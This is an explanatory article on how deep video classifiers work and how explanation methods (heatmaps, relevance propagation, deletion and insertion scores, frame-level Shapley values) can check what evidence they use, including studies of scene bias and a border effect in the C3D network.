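# Explaining the Decisions of Deep Video Classifiers, and What Explanations Can Verify

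## How video classifiers work and why their decisions are hard to check

A video classifier is a model that takes a sequence of frames and returns a score for each possible label. The labels may be actions ("swimming", "opening a drawer"), events in a football match, or the verdicts "real" and "fake". Deep video classifiers are neural networks that learn to link frames to labels from thousands of labelled recordings, and nobody writes down the rule they apply. *SMART-VISION* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of action recognition, lists uses in surveillance, self-driving cars, robots, shops without checkouts and sports coaching. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test videos that receive the right label. Accuracy doesn't show which part of a video produced the label, so researchers have developed explanation methods to find out.

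### From frames to a label

A sampling step discards most of the recording before any network runs. Ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second contain 250 frames. The classifier receives a clip, often 8 to 16 frames, each shrunk to a small square. If the sampler spaces 16 frames evenly over the ten seconds, they are about 0.6 seconds apart, and a single handclap can happen between two frames. An operator can run the model on several clips from a longer recording and average the scores.

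The earliest deep models processed each frame as a separate image. A convolutional network slides a small grid of learned weights, called a kernel, across the image and records how well the pixels match it at each position. Early kernels respond to edges and corners, and later ones respond to textures and parts of objects. Pooling the results from separate frames loses their order, which matters more for some labels than others. AlShami and colleagues give the example of throwing a ball and holding a ball, which need more than still images to tell apart. To address this, engineers either fed the frame features into a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, or added a second network that worked on optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves between frames.

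A 3D convolution uses a kernel that extends across time as well as height and width. The clip is treated as a block with these three dimensions, and the kernel slides along all of them. A kernel that spans 3 × 3 pixels and 3 frames covers 27 positions, each with three colour values, so it multiplies 81 values by 81 weights and adds the products. If the weights are −1 in the first frame, 0 in the second and +1 in the third, a patch that doesn't change gives zero and a patch that brightens gives a positive number. Training seldom produces such simple weights, and most learned kernels respond to a mix of spatial pattern and change over time.

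Transformers cut the clip into space-time patches instead. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, groups frames in pairs, and each pair yields a 16 × 16 grid of patches (*OnlyAct*, 2026), so sixteen frames give 8 × 256 = 2,048 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and then applies attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of the other tokens. The weights depend on how well the tokens match. After one such layer, a token from the top left corner of the first frame can contain information from the last frame. At the end of either kind of network, a small classifying layer computes one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1.

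By 2026 several generations of these models are in use. Researchers still test explanation methods on convolutional networks such as SlowFast and TSM. Transformers differ mainly in how they are trained. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares TimeSformer, VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2. TimeSformer learns everything from labelled videos. VideoMAE first learns to fill in hidden patches, and then all its weights are adjusted to the labels. V-JEPA 2's weights stay frozen, and only a small "probe" on top learns the labels. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen weights throughout, both for its own billion-parameter model VANE and for rivals that include V-JEPA 2.1 and the image model DINOv3. Video-language models such as InternVL3 answer questions about a video in words, and work as classifiers when the question comes with a list of possible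 labels. VL-JEPA, the video-language model in *Action100M* (2026), recognises actions from 8 or 32 frames without any training on the test's own labels.

### Why the evidence is hard to see

Video classifiers' decisions are hard to check partly because their inputs are large. A clip of sixteen 112 × 112 colour frames contains 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 numbers, four times the 150,528 in a 224 × 224 colour image, a usual size for image classifiers. Testing the effect of removing parts of the input is also difficult, because sixteen frames alone allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of frames to keep or drop.

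Decisions are also hard to check because video classifiers mix space and time. A 3D kernel outputs one number that depends on both what was in the patch and how it changed, and the number alone does not show how much each contributed. V-JEPA 2 mixes them further, since each of its tokens covers two frames from the first layer onward. *OnlyAct* reports that the resulting features carry a good deal of information about the action but remain entangled with the scene. An engineer who finds that a feature mattered still does not know whether the movement or the scene was responsible.

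Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so removing one frame at a time, the most natural test, fails to show which frames matter. Suppose a model can recognise a dive from any one of frames 6 to 10. Removing just one of them leaves its confidence at 0.9, because the others hold the same evidence. Each frame therefore seems unimportant when tested alone, even though removing all five might lower the confidence to 0.1.

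The datasets are the last source of opacity. Many labels can be predicted without a video. *Removing the Background by Adding the Background* (2020) notes that one network reached 85% accuracy on UCF101, a standard set of action clips, with only three frames per video in training. Other labels depend on the order of frames. Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, has separate classes for pushing something from left to right and from right to left, and a still from the middle of either would look much the same. In results from Yao and colleagues, DINOv2, which learned from still images only, scored 83.6% with a probe on top on Kinetics-400 (400 classes of human action from YouTube) but 50.7% on Something-Something V2. V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, scored 86.5% and 75.5%. A high score on Kinetics is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned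 anything about movement.

Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, put the idea into a formula. Let φ be a reduced version of each video, for instance a bare list of the objects in it, or its middle frame alone. The bias of a dataset towards φ is the best accuracy that any model can reach from φ:

M(D, φ) = max over models γ of M(D, γ_φ)

where D is the dataset and γ_φ a model whose only input is φ. Nobody can try every model, so they approximated. A vision-language model described the frames in text, a language model deleted everything except the objects, and a text classifier guessed the label from what remained. Across twelve popular datasets, they found many videos whose objects alone gave the answer. They are careful to add that a high bias need not be a fault, since recognising an action properly does involve recognising objects.

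### Kinds of explanation

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a clip shows a person swimming front crawl in an indoor pool for sixteen frames, and a classifier labels it "swimming" with a confidence of 0.9.

An **attribution** gives each pixel, region or frame a number for its contribution to the score. For the pool clip, it might give 0.5 to the lane ropes and 0.1 to the swimmer's arms. Most software draws these numbers as a heatmap over the frames, also called a saliency map. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) describes two main ways to get them. Gradient methods measure how much the score would change if one input number changed slightly. They need access to the network's weights and one or a few passes through it. Perturbation methods cover, blur or delete part of the input and run the model again. They work on a model whose weights are secret,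 but they take many runs, and the result holds only for the pieces removed and the way of removing them.

A **concept-based explanation** uses recognisable things instead of pixels. For the pool clip, the concepts are "water", "lane rope" and "arm stroke", each with a weight. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) contrasts this with a heatmap, which marks a place without naming what the model recognised there. A heatmap over the swimmer's shoulder could mean that the model recognised skin, a swimsuit or a rotating arm.

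Both of these can be **post-hoc**, meaning that someone computes the explanation for a finished model without changing it. An engineer who downloads the swimming classifier and produces a heatmap for the pool clip has a post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. A **concept bottleneck** first predicts scores for named concepts, then computes its label from those scores alone. For example, the score for "swimming" might be 0.6 times the score for "arm stroke" plus 0.4 times the score for "water". *Concepts in Motion* (2025) presents a concept bottleneck for video that also records when in the video each concept contributed to the label.

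A **counterfactual explanation** is a slightly changed input that makes the model give a different label. If tinting the pool green without altering any movement changes the label to "mowing the lawn", the edited clip is the explanation. Abhishek and Kamath cover a closely related family called contrastive methods, which aim to explain why the model chose one label and not another.

The green pool would expose a **shortcut**, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Nearly every swimming video contains a pool, so a model can do well in training by detecting pools. A shortcut may not be one a person would expect. Shvetsova and colleagues distinguish common-sense associations, such as a piano with "playing piano", from associations particular to one dataset, such as mirrors and flowers with "apply makeup". Related papers call much the same problem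 bias. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses the term "static bias" for predictions that rely on backgrounds or objects instead of human movement.

Most of the disputes in this field involve the difference between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility. **Faithfulness** is how well the explanation matches what the model used, and **plausibility** is how reasonable it looks to a person. If a classifier used the water in a swimming video, a heatmap that highlights the swimmer is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights the water is faithful even though a viewer may well dismiss it as a bad heatmap.

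Adebayo and colleagues, whose work Abhishek and Kamath review, tested popular heatmap methods by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. This erases what the model learned, so a faithful heatmap should change beyond recognition. Two widely used gradient methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed these checks. Their maps trace features such as edges, which viewers readily take for the outline of the right object. Abhishek and Kamath warn that researchers who judge explanations by eye risk confirming what they already expected.

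### The case against borrowed image explanations

Most explanation methods were first developed for photographs. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, argued early on that these methods do not work well when applied to video, and later work on video explanation largely starts from this criticism.

Methods for explaining image classifiers are technically easy to apply to video. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts from the model's output and passes shares of it back through the layers until every input value has a share, and the arithmetic is the same for a single image or a block of frames. The resulting heatmap is harder to interpret for video because a region may be bright due to its appearance or its movement, and the map has one number for both. A viewer can only guess which mattered by comparing similar regions from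 frame to frame.

A video heatmap is also hard to follow when played as an animation, and laying its frames out side by side creates clutter or loses the sense of sequence. Methods such as LIME, which divide an image into segments and switch them on and off, already give unstable explanations for photographs, and Hiley and colleagues expected the same for segments that extend through time. They knew of only two white-box methods (those that need access to the network's internals) developed solely for video, one of them their own. Their method splits relevance into spatial and temporal parts, and they reported that some objects mattered much more for their motion than for their appearance.

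Their paper ends by recommending that explanation methods be designed for video from the start, light enough to run in near real time, and suited to the people who will use them. It is a survey and an argument with no new experiment, so it establishes that a heatmap cannot separate the two kinds of evidence, but not how often anyone was misled. *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis*, a later survey, also finds that explanation techniques treat space and time together and do not distinguish what role movement plays. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) open *Disentangling Where and When* with almost the same objection, seven years after the first paper.

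### Scoring an explanation by deletion and insertion

Looking at a heatmap cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, but a deletion test on the model can check this. The test ranks a clip's frames from most to least important according to the explanation. It then removes them a quarter at a time, most important first, and records the classifier's confidence in the original label after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, confidence should drop sharply early on. **Deletion AUC** is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of frames removed, and lower is better.

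| Share of ranked frames removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, good ranking | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Confidence, poor ranking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The area for each step is the average of the confidence at its two ends, multiplied by its width, 0.25. For the good ranking, the four steps give 0.15, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.025, which add up to 0.25. The total for the poor ranking is 0.55. The comparison is fair only for the same model and clip, because a classifier whose confidence starts at 0.4 will have a small area whatever the ranking.

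**Insertion AUC** reverses the procedure. It starts from a clip with all the evidence removed and restores the highest-ranked frames first. A good ranking makes the confidence rise early, so a higher score is better. For example, confidences of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 give a score of 0.70. Researchers can also run both tests on pixels or regions.

When a frame is removed, the network still needs an input in its place. If that input is a black rectangle, the clip flickers in a way that no training video did, so the confidence may fall because the evidence has gone or because the input has become strange. Hiley and colleagues reported this objection from image research, along with a remedy by Hooker and colleagues, who deleted the top-ranked pixels throughout the dataset, trained a new model on what was left, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Models retrained in this way did surprisingly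 well with very little of the image remaining. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a new model rather than the one that needed explaining.

For video, Vasu and colleagues blur unwanted regions and replace unwanted frames with copies of the nearest frame they keep, which stops the motion without adding new content. They also argue that insertion AUC favours explanations that mark large areas. That seems right, since restoring more of the clip generally helps the classifier, but their own method produces small masks, so they have an interest in making this criticism.

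### What there is to verify

A good deletion score can indicate that a heatmap is faithful, meaning that it shows what the classifier used, but it doesn't show that the classifier should be trusted. If a classifier recognizes swimming only from the pool, a heatmap that highlights the pool can score very well. High test accuracy doesn't establish that the classifier should be trusted either.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) measures how often models name the action associated with the background instead of the one the person is performing. Its test videos place a person performing one action on the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Slow-Only, a convolutional classifier, named the person's action in 11.71% of these videos and the background's action in 26.24%. CLIP, an image-and-text model that received only the middle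 frame, did worse on some backgrounds than others. It answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89.09% of the videos whose background came from that action. Increasing InternVL3 from 8 billion to 78 billion parameters barely changed how often it picked the background's action from five possible answers (48.84% and 48.39%), but giving it more frames did help.

Accuracy on an ordinary test can even rank models in the wrong order. On one such test with 50 classes, Zhou and colleagues measured 49.93% accuracy for Slow-Only and 23.46% for a version that received only the cut-out human figure. On the swapped videos, the cut-out version identified the person's action 23.34% of the time, against 9.62% for Slow-Only, and predicted the action associated with the background 2.09% of the time, against 23.42%. A buyer who saw only the ordinary test results would choose the model that depends on scenery.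 That might be a reasonable choice for footage where scenery and action always go together, but the buyer ought to know about the dependence.

Vasu and colleagues call accuracy on a test set "necessary but insufficient". In their example, one model recognises "put-down plate" by the plate, so it will fail when a hand hides the plate. Another recognises it by the downward movement of the hand, so it will fail when somebody lowers a pan. Both can have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show which evidence a model uses. Researchers can, however, measure how heavily a model relies on appearance instead of motion.

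The medical survey defines verification as being able to evaluate whether a system does what it is supposed to do. For a video classifier, "verifying trustworthiness" breaks up into four questions:

1. What evidence did the model use for this video?
2. Was it the right evidence?
3. Does the model use that evidence across many videos?
4. Can a person check the answer?

The deletion and insertion tests directly address whether an explanation is faithful, meaning whether it identifies the evidence the model used. Whether that evidence was right depends on what the label means and where the model will be used, not on the network itself. For example, water is good evidence of swimming if the system sorts holiday videos, but poor evidence if it has to raise an alarm when a swimmer stops moving. An explanation method can show the evidence, but someone who knows the task has to judge it.

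A heatmap is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one decision, so it can't show whether a model behaves consistently across videos. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019), an early paper on scene bias, showed heatmaps in which a model attended to the surroundings and got the action wrong, then attended to the people after a change in training. These heatmaps illustrate a suspected habit, but finding out whether it is general requires combining explanations across a whole dataset or running a controlled test like the one with swapped backgrounds. *TraCE* (2026), which explains decisions through the paths that people and objects trace, similarly cautions that a plausible concept explanation does not guarantee that the model behaves correctly.

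Whether a person can check the answer depends on the person as much as on the method. A machine-learning engineer may be content with a block of relevance scores. Hiley and colleagues doubted that a user without that background would get much from an explanation of a 3D network, even a faithful one. Checking also takes longer when there is more footage, because somebody has to watch the video to know whether the highlighted moment matches the label.

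## A sports classifier that relies on the edges of its clips

Averaging heatmaps over many videos can reveal a pattern in a classifier's decisions that a single heatmap cannot. In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) did this for C3D, a 3D convolutional network trained on Sports-1M, a collection of about a million YouTube videos in 487 sports classes. C3D processes clips of 16 consecutive frames, or about 0.64 seconds at 25 frames a second. The researchers explained its decisions on 1,000 test videos using deep Taylor decomposition, which to their knowledge nobody had applied to a neural network for video before. On average, the first and last frames of a clip received more of the credit than the frames in between, which they called the border effect.

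### How relevance propagation divides a score

Deep Taylor decomposition is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of a label's score back through the layers. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. Suppose a neuron has inputs 3 and 1, with weights 1 and 2. Its output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If its relevance is also 5, the input of 3 receives a relevance of 3 and the input of 1 receives 2. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from all of them:

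Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i, Rᵢ is its relevance, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is its weight towards neuron j in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. Under the conservation rule, each layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the relevances of all pixels in all frames add up to the score.

Setting negative weights to zero leaves evidence against the label out of the heatmap. Suppose the same neuron has such evidence as a third input, with a value of 2 and a weight of −1. Its output falls to 3. If its relevance is also 3, the original inputs receive 1.8 and 1.2, and the new one receives nothing.

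Conservation alone guarantees very little, because a map can conserve the score by spreading it evenly over the image or by giving all of it to the first pixel, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They therefore justify their way of dividing relevance with the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slope at a chosen point. They choose a "root point", an input similar to the real one but with a score of zero, such as a photograph of a building with the building blurred out. A pixel's relevance is the slope at the root point multiplied by the difference between the real pixel and the root pixel.

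Finding a root point for an entire deep network is slow and sometimes impossible, so they find one for each neuron instead. The two-input neuron gives zero when both inputs are zero, so that is its root point. Its slopes are 1 and 2, and the inputs differ from the root by 3 and 1, so the relevances are again 3 and 2. For the pixels, they use a variant of the rule that accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

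An older method, gradient sensitivity, squares the slope of the score at the actual input. For the two-input neuron this gives 1 and 4, so the input that contributed less to the output appears four times as important. If both inputs double, the output rises to 10 and the relevances to 6 and 4, but the sensitivities stay at 1 and 4. Sensitivity describes how the score would vary if the inputs changed slightly, while relevance divides the score among the inputs. Somebody looking for a small edit that would change the label may well prefer sensitivity, but it can mislead as an account of what produced the label. When Montavon and colleagues applied sensitivity to a network that detects handwritten digits, it put considerable weight on the blank margins of the image.

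### From heatmaps to a border effect

Anders and colleagues first noticed the border effect in individual heatmaps. In a clip that C3D labelled "tumbling", relevance propagation highlighted the hands, especially where they touched the trampoline, but not the trees in the background. The relevance was also more concentrated near the ends of the clip than in a heatmap from an untrained copy of C3D, and some other videos showed this more clearly. To measure the effect over many videos, they added up the relevance of all the pixels in each of a clip's sixteen frames and divided each sum by the total for the clip. If every frame mattered equally, each frame's share would be 6.25%.

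They averaged the shares over the videos and fitted a quadratic curve:

q(t) = Bt² + Ct + D

where t is the frame's position in the clip. A positive B means that the curve rises towards both ends, and a negative B means that it bulges in the middle. They also fitted a straight line, whose slope L is positive when later frames receive more relevance than earlier ones.

| | B | Fitted share, frame 1 | Frame 8 | Frame 16 | L |
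|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor, trained network | 0.0010 | 9% | 4% | 10% | 0.0007 |
| Sensitivity, trained network | 0.0018 | 14% | 2% | 11% | −0.0012 |
| Deep Taylor, untrained network | −0.0005 | 5% | 7% | 4% | −0.0002 |

The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients, with the frames numbered from 1 to 16. They are approximate because the paper gives the coefficients to only four decimal places. Even so, a B of 0.0010 is a large effect, since on the fitted curve an end frame of the average clip has more than twice the relevance of a middle frame.

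Researchers had explained the same network before without reporting this effect. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) tested their heatmap method, Grad-CAM++, on C3D with 3,000 Sports-1M videos. To compare its faithfulness with that of the older Grad-CAM, they gave the network only the highlighted parts of each clip and measured the loss of confidence, which averaged 59.79% for Grad-CAM++ and 95.26% for Grad-CAM. They did not examine how either method distributes relevance over time. Anders and colleagues did, but they did not test faithfulness.

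### What the untrained network rules out

A curve that rises at both ends might come from the network's architecture or the propagation rule rather than from what C3D learned. The untrained network controls for this because it has the same architecture and uses the same rule, but its weights are random. If the architecture and rule were enough to produce a border effect, the untrained network would show one too.

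It shows a bulge in the middle instead, which Anders and colleagues attribute to the middle frames having more connections to the output. A kernel that spans three frames covers frame 8 from three positions, centred on frames 7, 8 and 9, but covers frame 1 from only two, centred on frames 1 and 2. Many layers of such kernels compound the difference. Training therefore reversed the pattern that the architecture produces by itself, and this reversal is better evidence than the border effect alone. Agreement between deep Taylor decomposition and sensitivity adds less, since both depend on the same weights.

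This comparison resembles the randomisation checks that Adebayo and colleagues later ran on image heatmaps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing such checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative. The outcome can also depend on how researchers measure the similarity of two heatmaps. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the weights in the last three feed-forward layers of an image network barely changed the maps from a propagation method called SplitLRP on two measures (about 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means no change), but a third measure gave 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits that third measure and cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation.

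Anders and colleagues largely avoid the measurement problem because they compare average curves and the curvature changes sign. Their control can't rule out an effect that requires both trained weights and the ends of a clip.

### Changing the step between frames

They explained this as the network trying to look beyond the clip. The end frames are closest to the context that a 0.64-second clip leaves out, and training may have given those frames more influence to compensate. If so, a clip that covers more of the video should show a weaker border effect.

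To test this, they changed the step between frames without changing the network. A step of 1 gives consecutive frames, as in training, and a step of 2 takes every other frame, so sixteen frames span about 1.2 seconds. They began at 1/16, which repeats a single frame sixteen times, and doubled the step until it reached 32. As they had predicted, the border effect was strong at small steps and shrank as the step grew.

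Zero padding could also explain these results. 3D convolutional networks commonly add zeros at both ends of a clip so that the kernels can cover the first and last frames. On sixteen copies of one frame, the earlier kernel with weights of −1, 0 and +1 in three successive frames gives zero throughout the middle. At the ends, it subtracts padding from a real frame, or the reverse, and registers a change that isn't in the video. A network with many such kernels could show a border effect in any still clip, and the effect would fade as larger steps brought more change into the middle. Anders and colleagues mention a demolition derby video with barely any motion that had more relevance at its borders than their other examples. Padding fits this observation at least as well as their explanation does. The results from the untrained network don't rule out padding either, because random weights would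 seldom form clean detectors of change.

The heatmap doesn't show which of the two accounts is correct, because its single number per pixel combines appearance and change. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) discusses filtering relevance maps for motion.

Using a step of 2 also raised C3D's top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among its five highest-scoring labels) from 60% to about 61%, without retraining. Anders and colleagues present this as a practical benefit of the explanation, but it is a weak one. They tried ten step sizes and mention no separate validation set, so they seem to have picked the best step on the same data they used to report the gain. If that data was the 1,000 explained videos, the standard error of a 60% accuracy is about 1.5 points, although testing the same videos at both steps makes the comparison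 somewhat more precise.

The border effect doesn't track accuracy closely either. It kept shrinking at larger steps, while accuracy fell again after a step of 2. An engineer could have found the best setting without a heatmap by testing the same ten. But the explanation gave a reason to test them, which is useful when a model has hundreds of settings that nobody has thought to vary.

### A second habit on which the methods disagree

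Anders and colleagues also reported a "lookahead effect", a tendency to give more relevance to the end of a clip than to its beginning. On the straight line fitted to the deep Taylor results, the last frame's share is about 1 percentage point higher than the first frame's. On the line fitted to the sensitivity results, it is about 1.8 points lower, so an analysis using only sensitivity would have found the opposite tendency. Both results may be correct because the methods measure different things, but then the network favours later frames only under one definition of importance.

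The proposed cause is more convincing than the overall average. Many YouTube videos open with a title screen that shows nothing of the sport. Anders and colleagues moved the clip through each video in steps of 8 frames, from frame 0 to frame 256. The slope was high for clips that began at frames 0, 8 and 16, then low and constant for later clips. One uninformative opening they give as an example comes from a video of mushing (dog-sled racing), which C3D labelled "gridiron football". A person can easily check whether the openings are uninformative by watching the first second of some of the videos.

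### Later checks on relevance over time

Researchers have since extended relevance propagation to transformers and to state-space models, which process a video as one long sequence and carry a running memory along it. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested MambaLRP, a version for state-space models, on the video classifier VideoMamba, using Kinetics-400 clips. After they randomised the classifier's weights, the new relevance maps had a correlation of only 0.067 with the originals, so the method passed the usual check. But this check did not expose a bias towards the first frame, where relevance peaked in 67.0% of clips, compared with 6.2% expected by chance.

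The cause is the order in which VideoMamba processes frames. It scans the clip in both directions, and the classifier takes its result from the end of the backward scan, just after the first frame. The model's memory of each frame decays as the scan continues. If each new frame reduced the older contents by a tenth, the last frame of a sixteen-frame clip would retain 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of its contribution, and the first frame would retain all of it. To separate this effect from the content of the clips, Trędowicz and colleagues ran the method on 40 clips of random noise. Relevance still declined from the first frame onwards, and the correlation between score and frame number was −0.51 for the Kinetics model and −0.72 for the Something-Something V2 model.

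Anders and colleagues tested their trained network on a single frame repeated sixteen times, which is the closest they came to testing it on noise. The border effect was strong even though the frames were identical, which suggests a fixed bias towards certain positions, whatever its origin.

An explanation that favors certain positions may still describe the network faithfully. VideoMamba's first frame has an advantage in reaching the output, and MambaLRP did well when Trędowicz and colleagues ranked whole frames and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. It scored 0.139 on Kinetics-400 and 0.184 on Something-Something V2. Their own method, READ, reduces the share of Kinetics clips whose attribution peaks at the first frame to 28.0%, and it scored 0.144 and 0.154. Removing most of the bias therefore came with only a slightly higher score on Kinetics-400 and a lower one on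 Something-Something V2.

The closest thing to a replication for convolutional networks is *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which applied relevance propagation to two architectures, I3D and TAM, with frames spread evenly over the whole video. The middle frames had the most relevance on Something-Something V2, but on Kinetics, according to the paper's main text, the first and last frames did. If so, the pattern depends on the training data, and missing context can't be the only cause, since these clips already span the whole video.

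Their appendix is unclear about which frames produce the edge pattern. It compares evenly spread frames with consecutive ones and attributes both the edge pattern and the middle pattern to the evenly spread frames, but then explains the edge pattern by a property of consecutive frames. If the edge pattern belongs to consecutive frames, the result agrees with that of Anders and colleagues, but as printed it supports neither side.

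Fan and colleagues altered the input to test what the relevance implied. Their networks make a prediction at each frame and average the results. For each prediction, they kept a window of frames and replaced everything outside it with copies of the window's first or last frame. Accuracy levelled off at windows of about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something V2, in models with 16 or 32 input frames, so most of the more distant frames added little. The corresponding test for C3D would compare the loss of confidence from replacing a clip's end frames with the loss from replacing the same number of middle frames. Without that test, the border effect shows where relevance propagation assigns relevance, but not how much C3D's labels depend on the end frames.

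## Which frames a decision depends on

Removing frames and rerunning the classifier is a direct way to find out how much it depends on them. *Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) combines the results of many such runs to give every frame a share of the score. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, preprint, October 2026) looks for small sets of frames that preserve the decision when all the others are removed. The two methods can give very different results for the same clip, mostly because neighbouring frames contain nearly the same evidence. Neither method shows where the evidence is within a frame. Finding that requires masks over pixels.

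### Sharing the score among frames

Price and Damen start from a frame's marginal contribution, which is the change in a label's score when frame i joins a set X′ of other frames from the clip:

Δᵢ(X′) = f(X′ ∪ {i}) − f(X′)

Here f is the model's score for the label, and the frames always stay in their original order. A frame's contribution depends on which frames are already in the set. A frame showing an open drawer adds a lot to an empty set but very little to a set that already has a frame showing one.

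In 1953 Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem for players who earn a reward together and have to divide it. His solution averages each player's marginal contribution over all the groups that the player could join. Applied to the n frames of a clip, it gives what Price and Damen call the Element Shapley Value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |X′|! (n − |X′| − 1)! / n! ] Δᵢ(X′)

The sum runs over every set X′ of frames that doesn't contain frame i, and |X′| is the number of frames in X′. The weight in square brackets is the probability that exactly the frames in X′ come before frame i in a random ordering of the frames.

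This is the only way of dividing the score that satisfies three axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the score for the whole clip minus the score for an empty one. For the empty clip, Price and Damen use the label's frequency in the training data.
- **Symmetry:** two frames that make the same difference to every set receive the same value.
- **Monotonicity:** if a frame adds at least as much to one label's score as to another's, whatever set it joins, its value for the first label is at least as high.

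Suppose a clip consists of two identical frames. Either frame alone gives a score of 0.8, both together also give 0.8, and an empty clip gives 0. Frame 1 adds 0.8 in the half of the possible orders where it is added first, and nothing in the half where it is added second. Its value is the average, 0.4, and so is the value of frame 2, even though removing either frame leaves the score unchanged. With sixteen identical frames, each is added first in one order out of sixteen, so each receives 0.8 / 16 = 0.05. A reader who sees sixteen values of 0.05 might well conclude that no frame matters much, although any one of them alone would give the full score of 0.8.

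The formula needs a score for every set of frames, including very small ones, but most video classifiers accept only a fixed number of frames. Price and Damen therefore built a multi-scale model. They trained a separate small classifier for each length from one to eight frames, using features extracted by the original network. To score a set of three frames, they average the one-frame classifier's scores for the three single frames, average the two-frame classifier's scores for the three pairs, and take the three-frame classifier's score for the whole set. The final score is the average of these three results.

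Longer clips need an approximation because the number of frame sets doubles with every extra frame. The approximation starts from single frames, extends the sets by one frame at a time, and keeps a random selection at each length. On sixteen-frame clips, with at most 256 sets per length and four rounds of sampling, it covered fewer than 19% of the sets, and its results had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact values. For a 49-frame video, it took about 49,000 evaluations instead of 10¹⁴.

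### Supporting and distracting frames

Price and Damen applied the method to two action classifiers on Something-Something V2. TRN learns relations between frames in order, while TSN averages the evidence from separate frames. Price and Damen call a frame supporting if its value is positive and distracting if its value is zero or negative. In eight-frame clips, an average of four frames lowered TRN's score for the correct label. They could remove six of the eight frames without losing accuracy by discarding those with the lowest values first.

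Discarding four frames in this way even raised accuracy by 20%, which shows that more frames can hurt and that the values identify the harmful ones. As they acknowledge, though, they calculated the values for the correct label, which nobody knows when a classifier is in use. The result therefore doesn't provide a way to build a better classifier. Rankings from two other attribution methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, raised accuracy by only 8% and 7%, but Shapley values had some advantage in this comparison because they are themselves averages of the effects of adding or removing frames.

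For TRN, the first or last frame was often the most supporting or the most distracting one in the clip, but frames in the middle had higher values on average. Anders and colleagues found a border effect in C3D, but their propagation rule leaves out evidence against the label, so their result can't show whether border frames also count against it.

Some labels had their own patterns. The later frames counted most for "plugging something into something", because they rule out another label in the dataset, "plugging something into something but pulling it right out". The early frames counted most for two objects moving away from each other.

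The same values can help diagnose a mistake. Subtracting a frame's value for the wrong label from its value for the correct one shows which label the frame favoured. In a clip of a rolling battery, the first frames favoured the incorrect label, "pulling something from left to right", while the frames in which the battery rolled contributed strongly to the correct one.

### When attribution methods disagree

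Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the slope of the score along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Suppose a score depends on one input, which goes from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1. The score rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 by the halfway point and then stays flat. The slope at the actual input is zero, which would suggest that the input had no effect. But the slope is 1.6 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.8, the full change in the score. With several inputs, the attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline.

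Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each one by how strongly the label's score responds to it, and adds them together. Price and Damen averaged the results of both methods over each frame. They also kept the negative values that Grad-CAM normally discards. These are the correlations they found between the methods' frame attributions:

| Methods | TRN | TSN |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.85 |
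| Shapley values and Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.82 |

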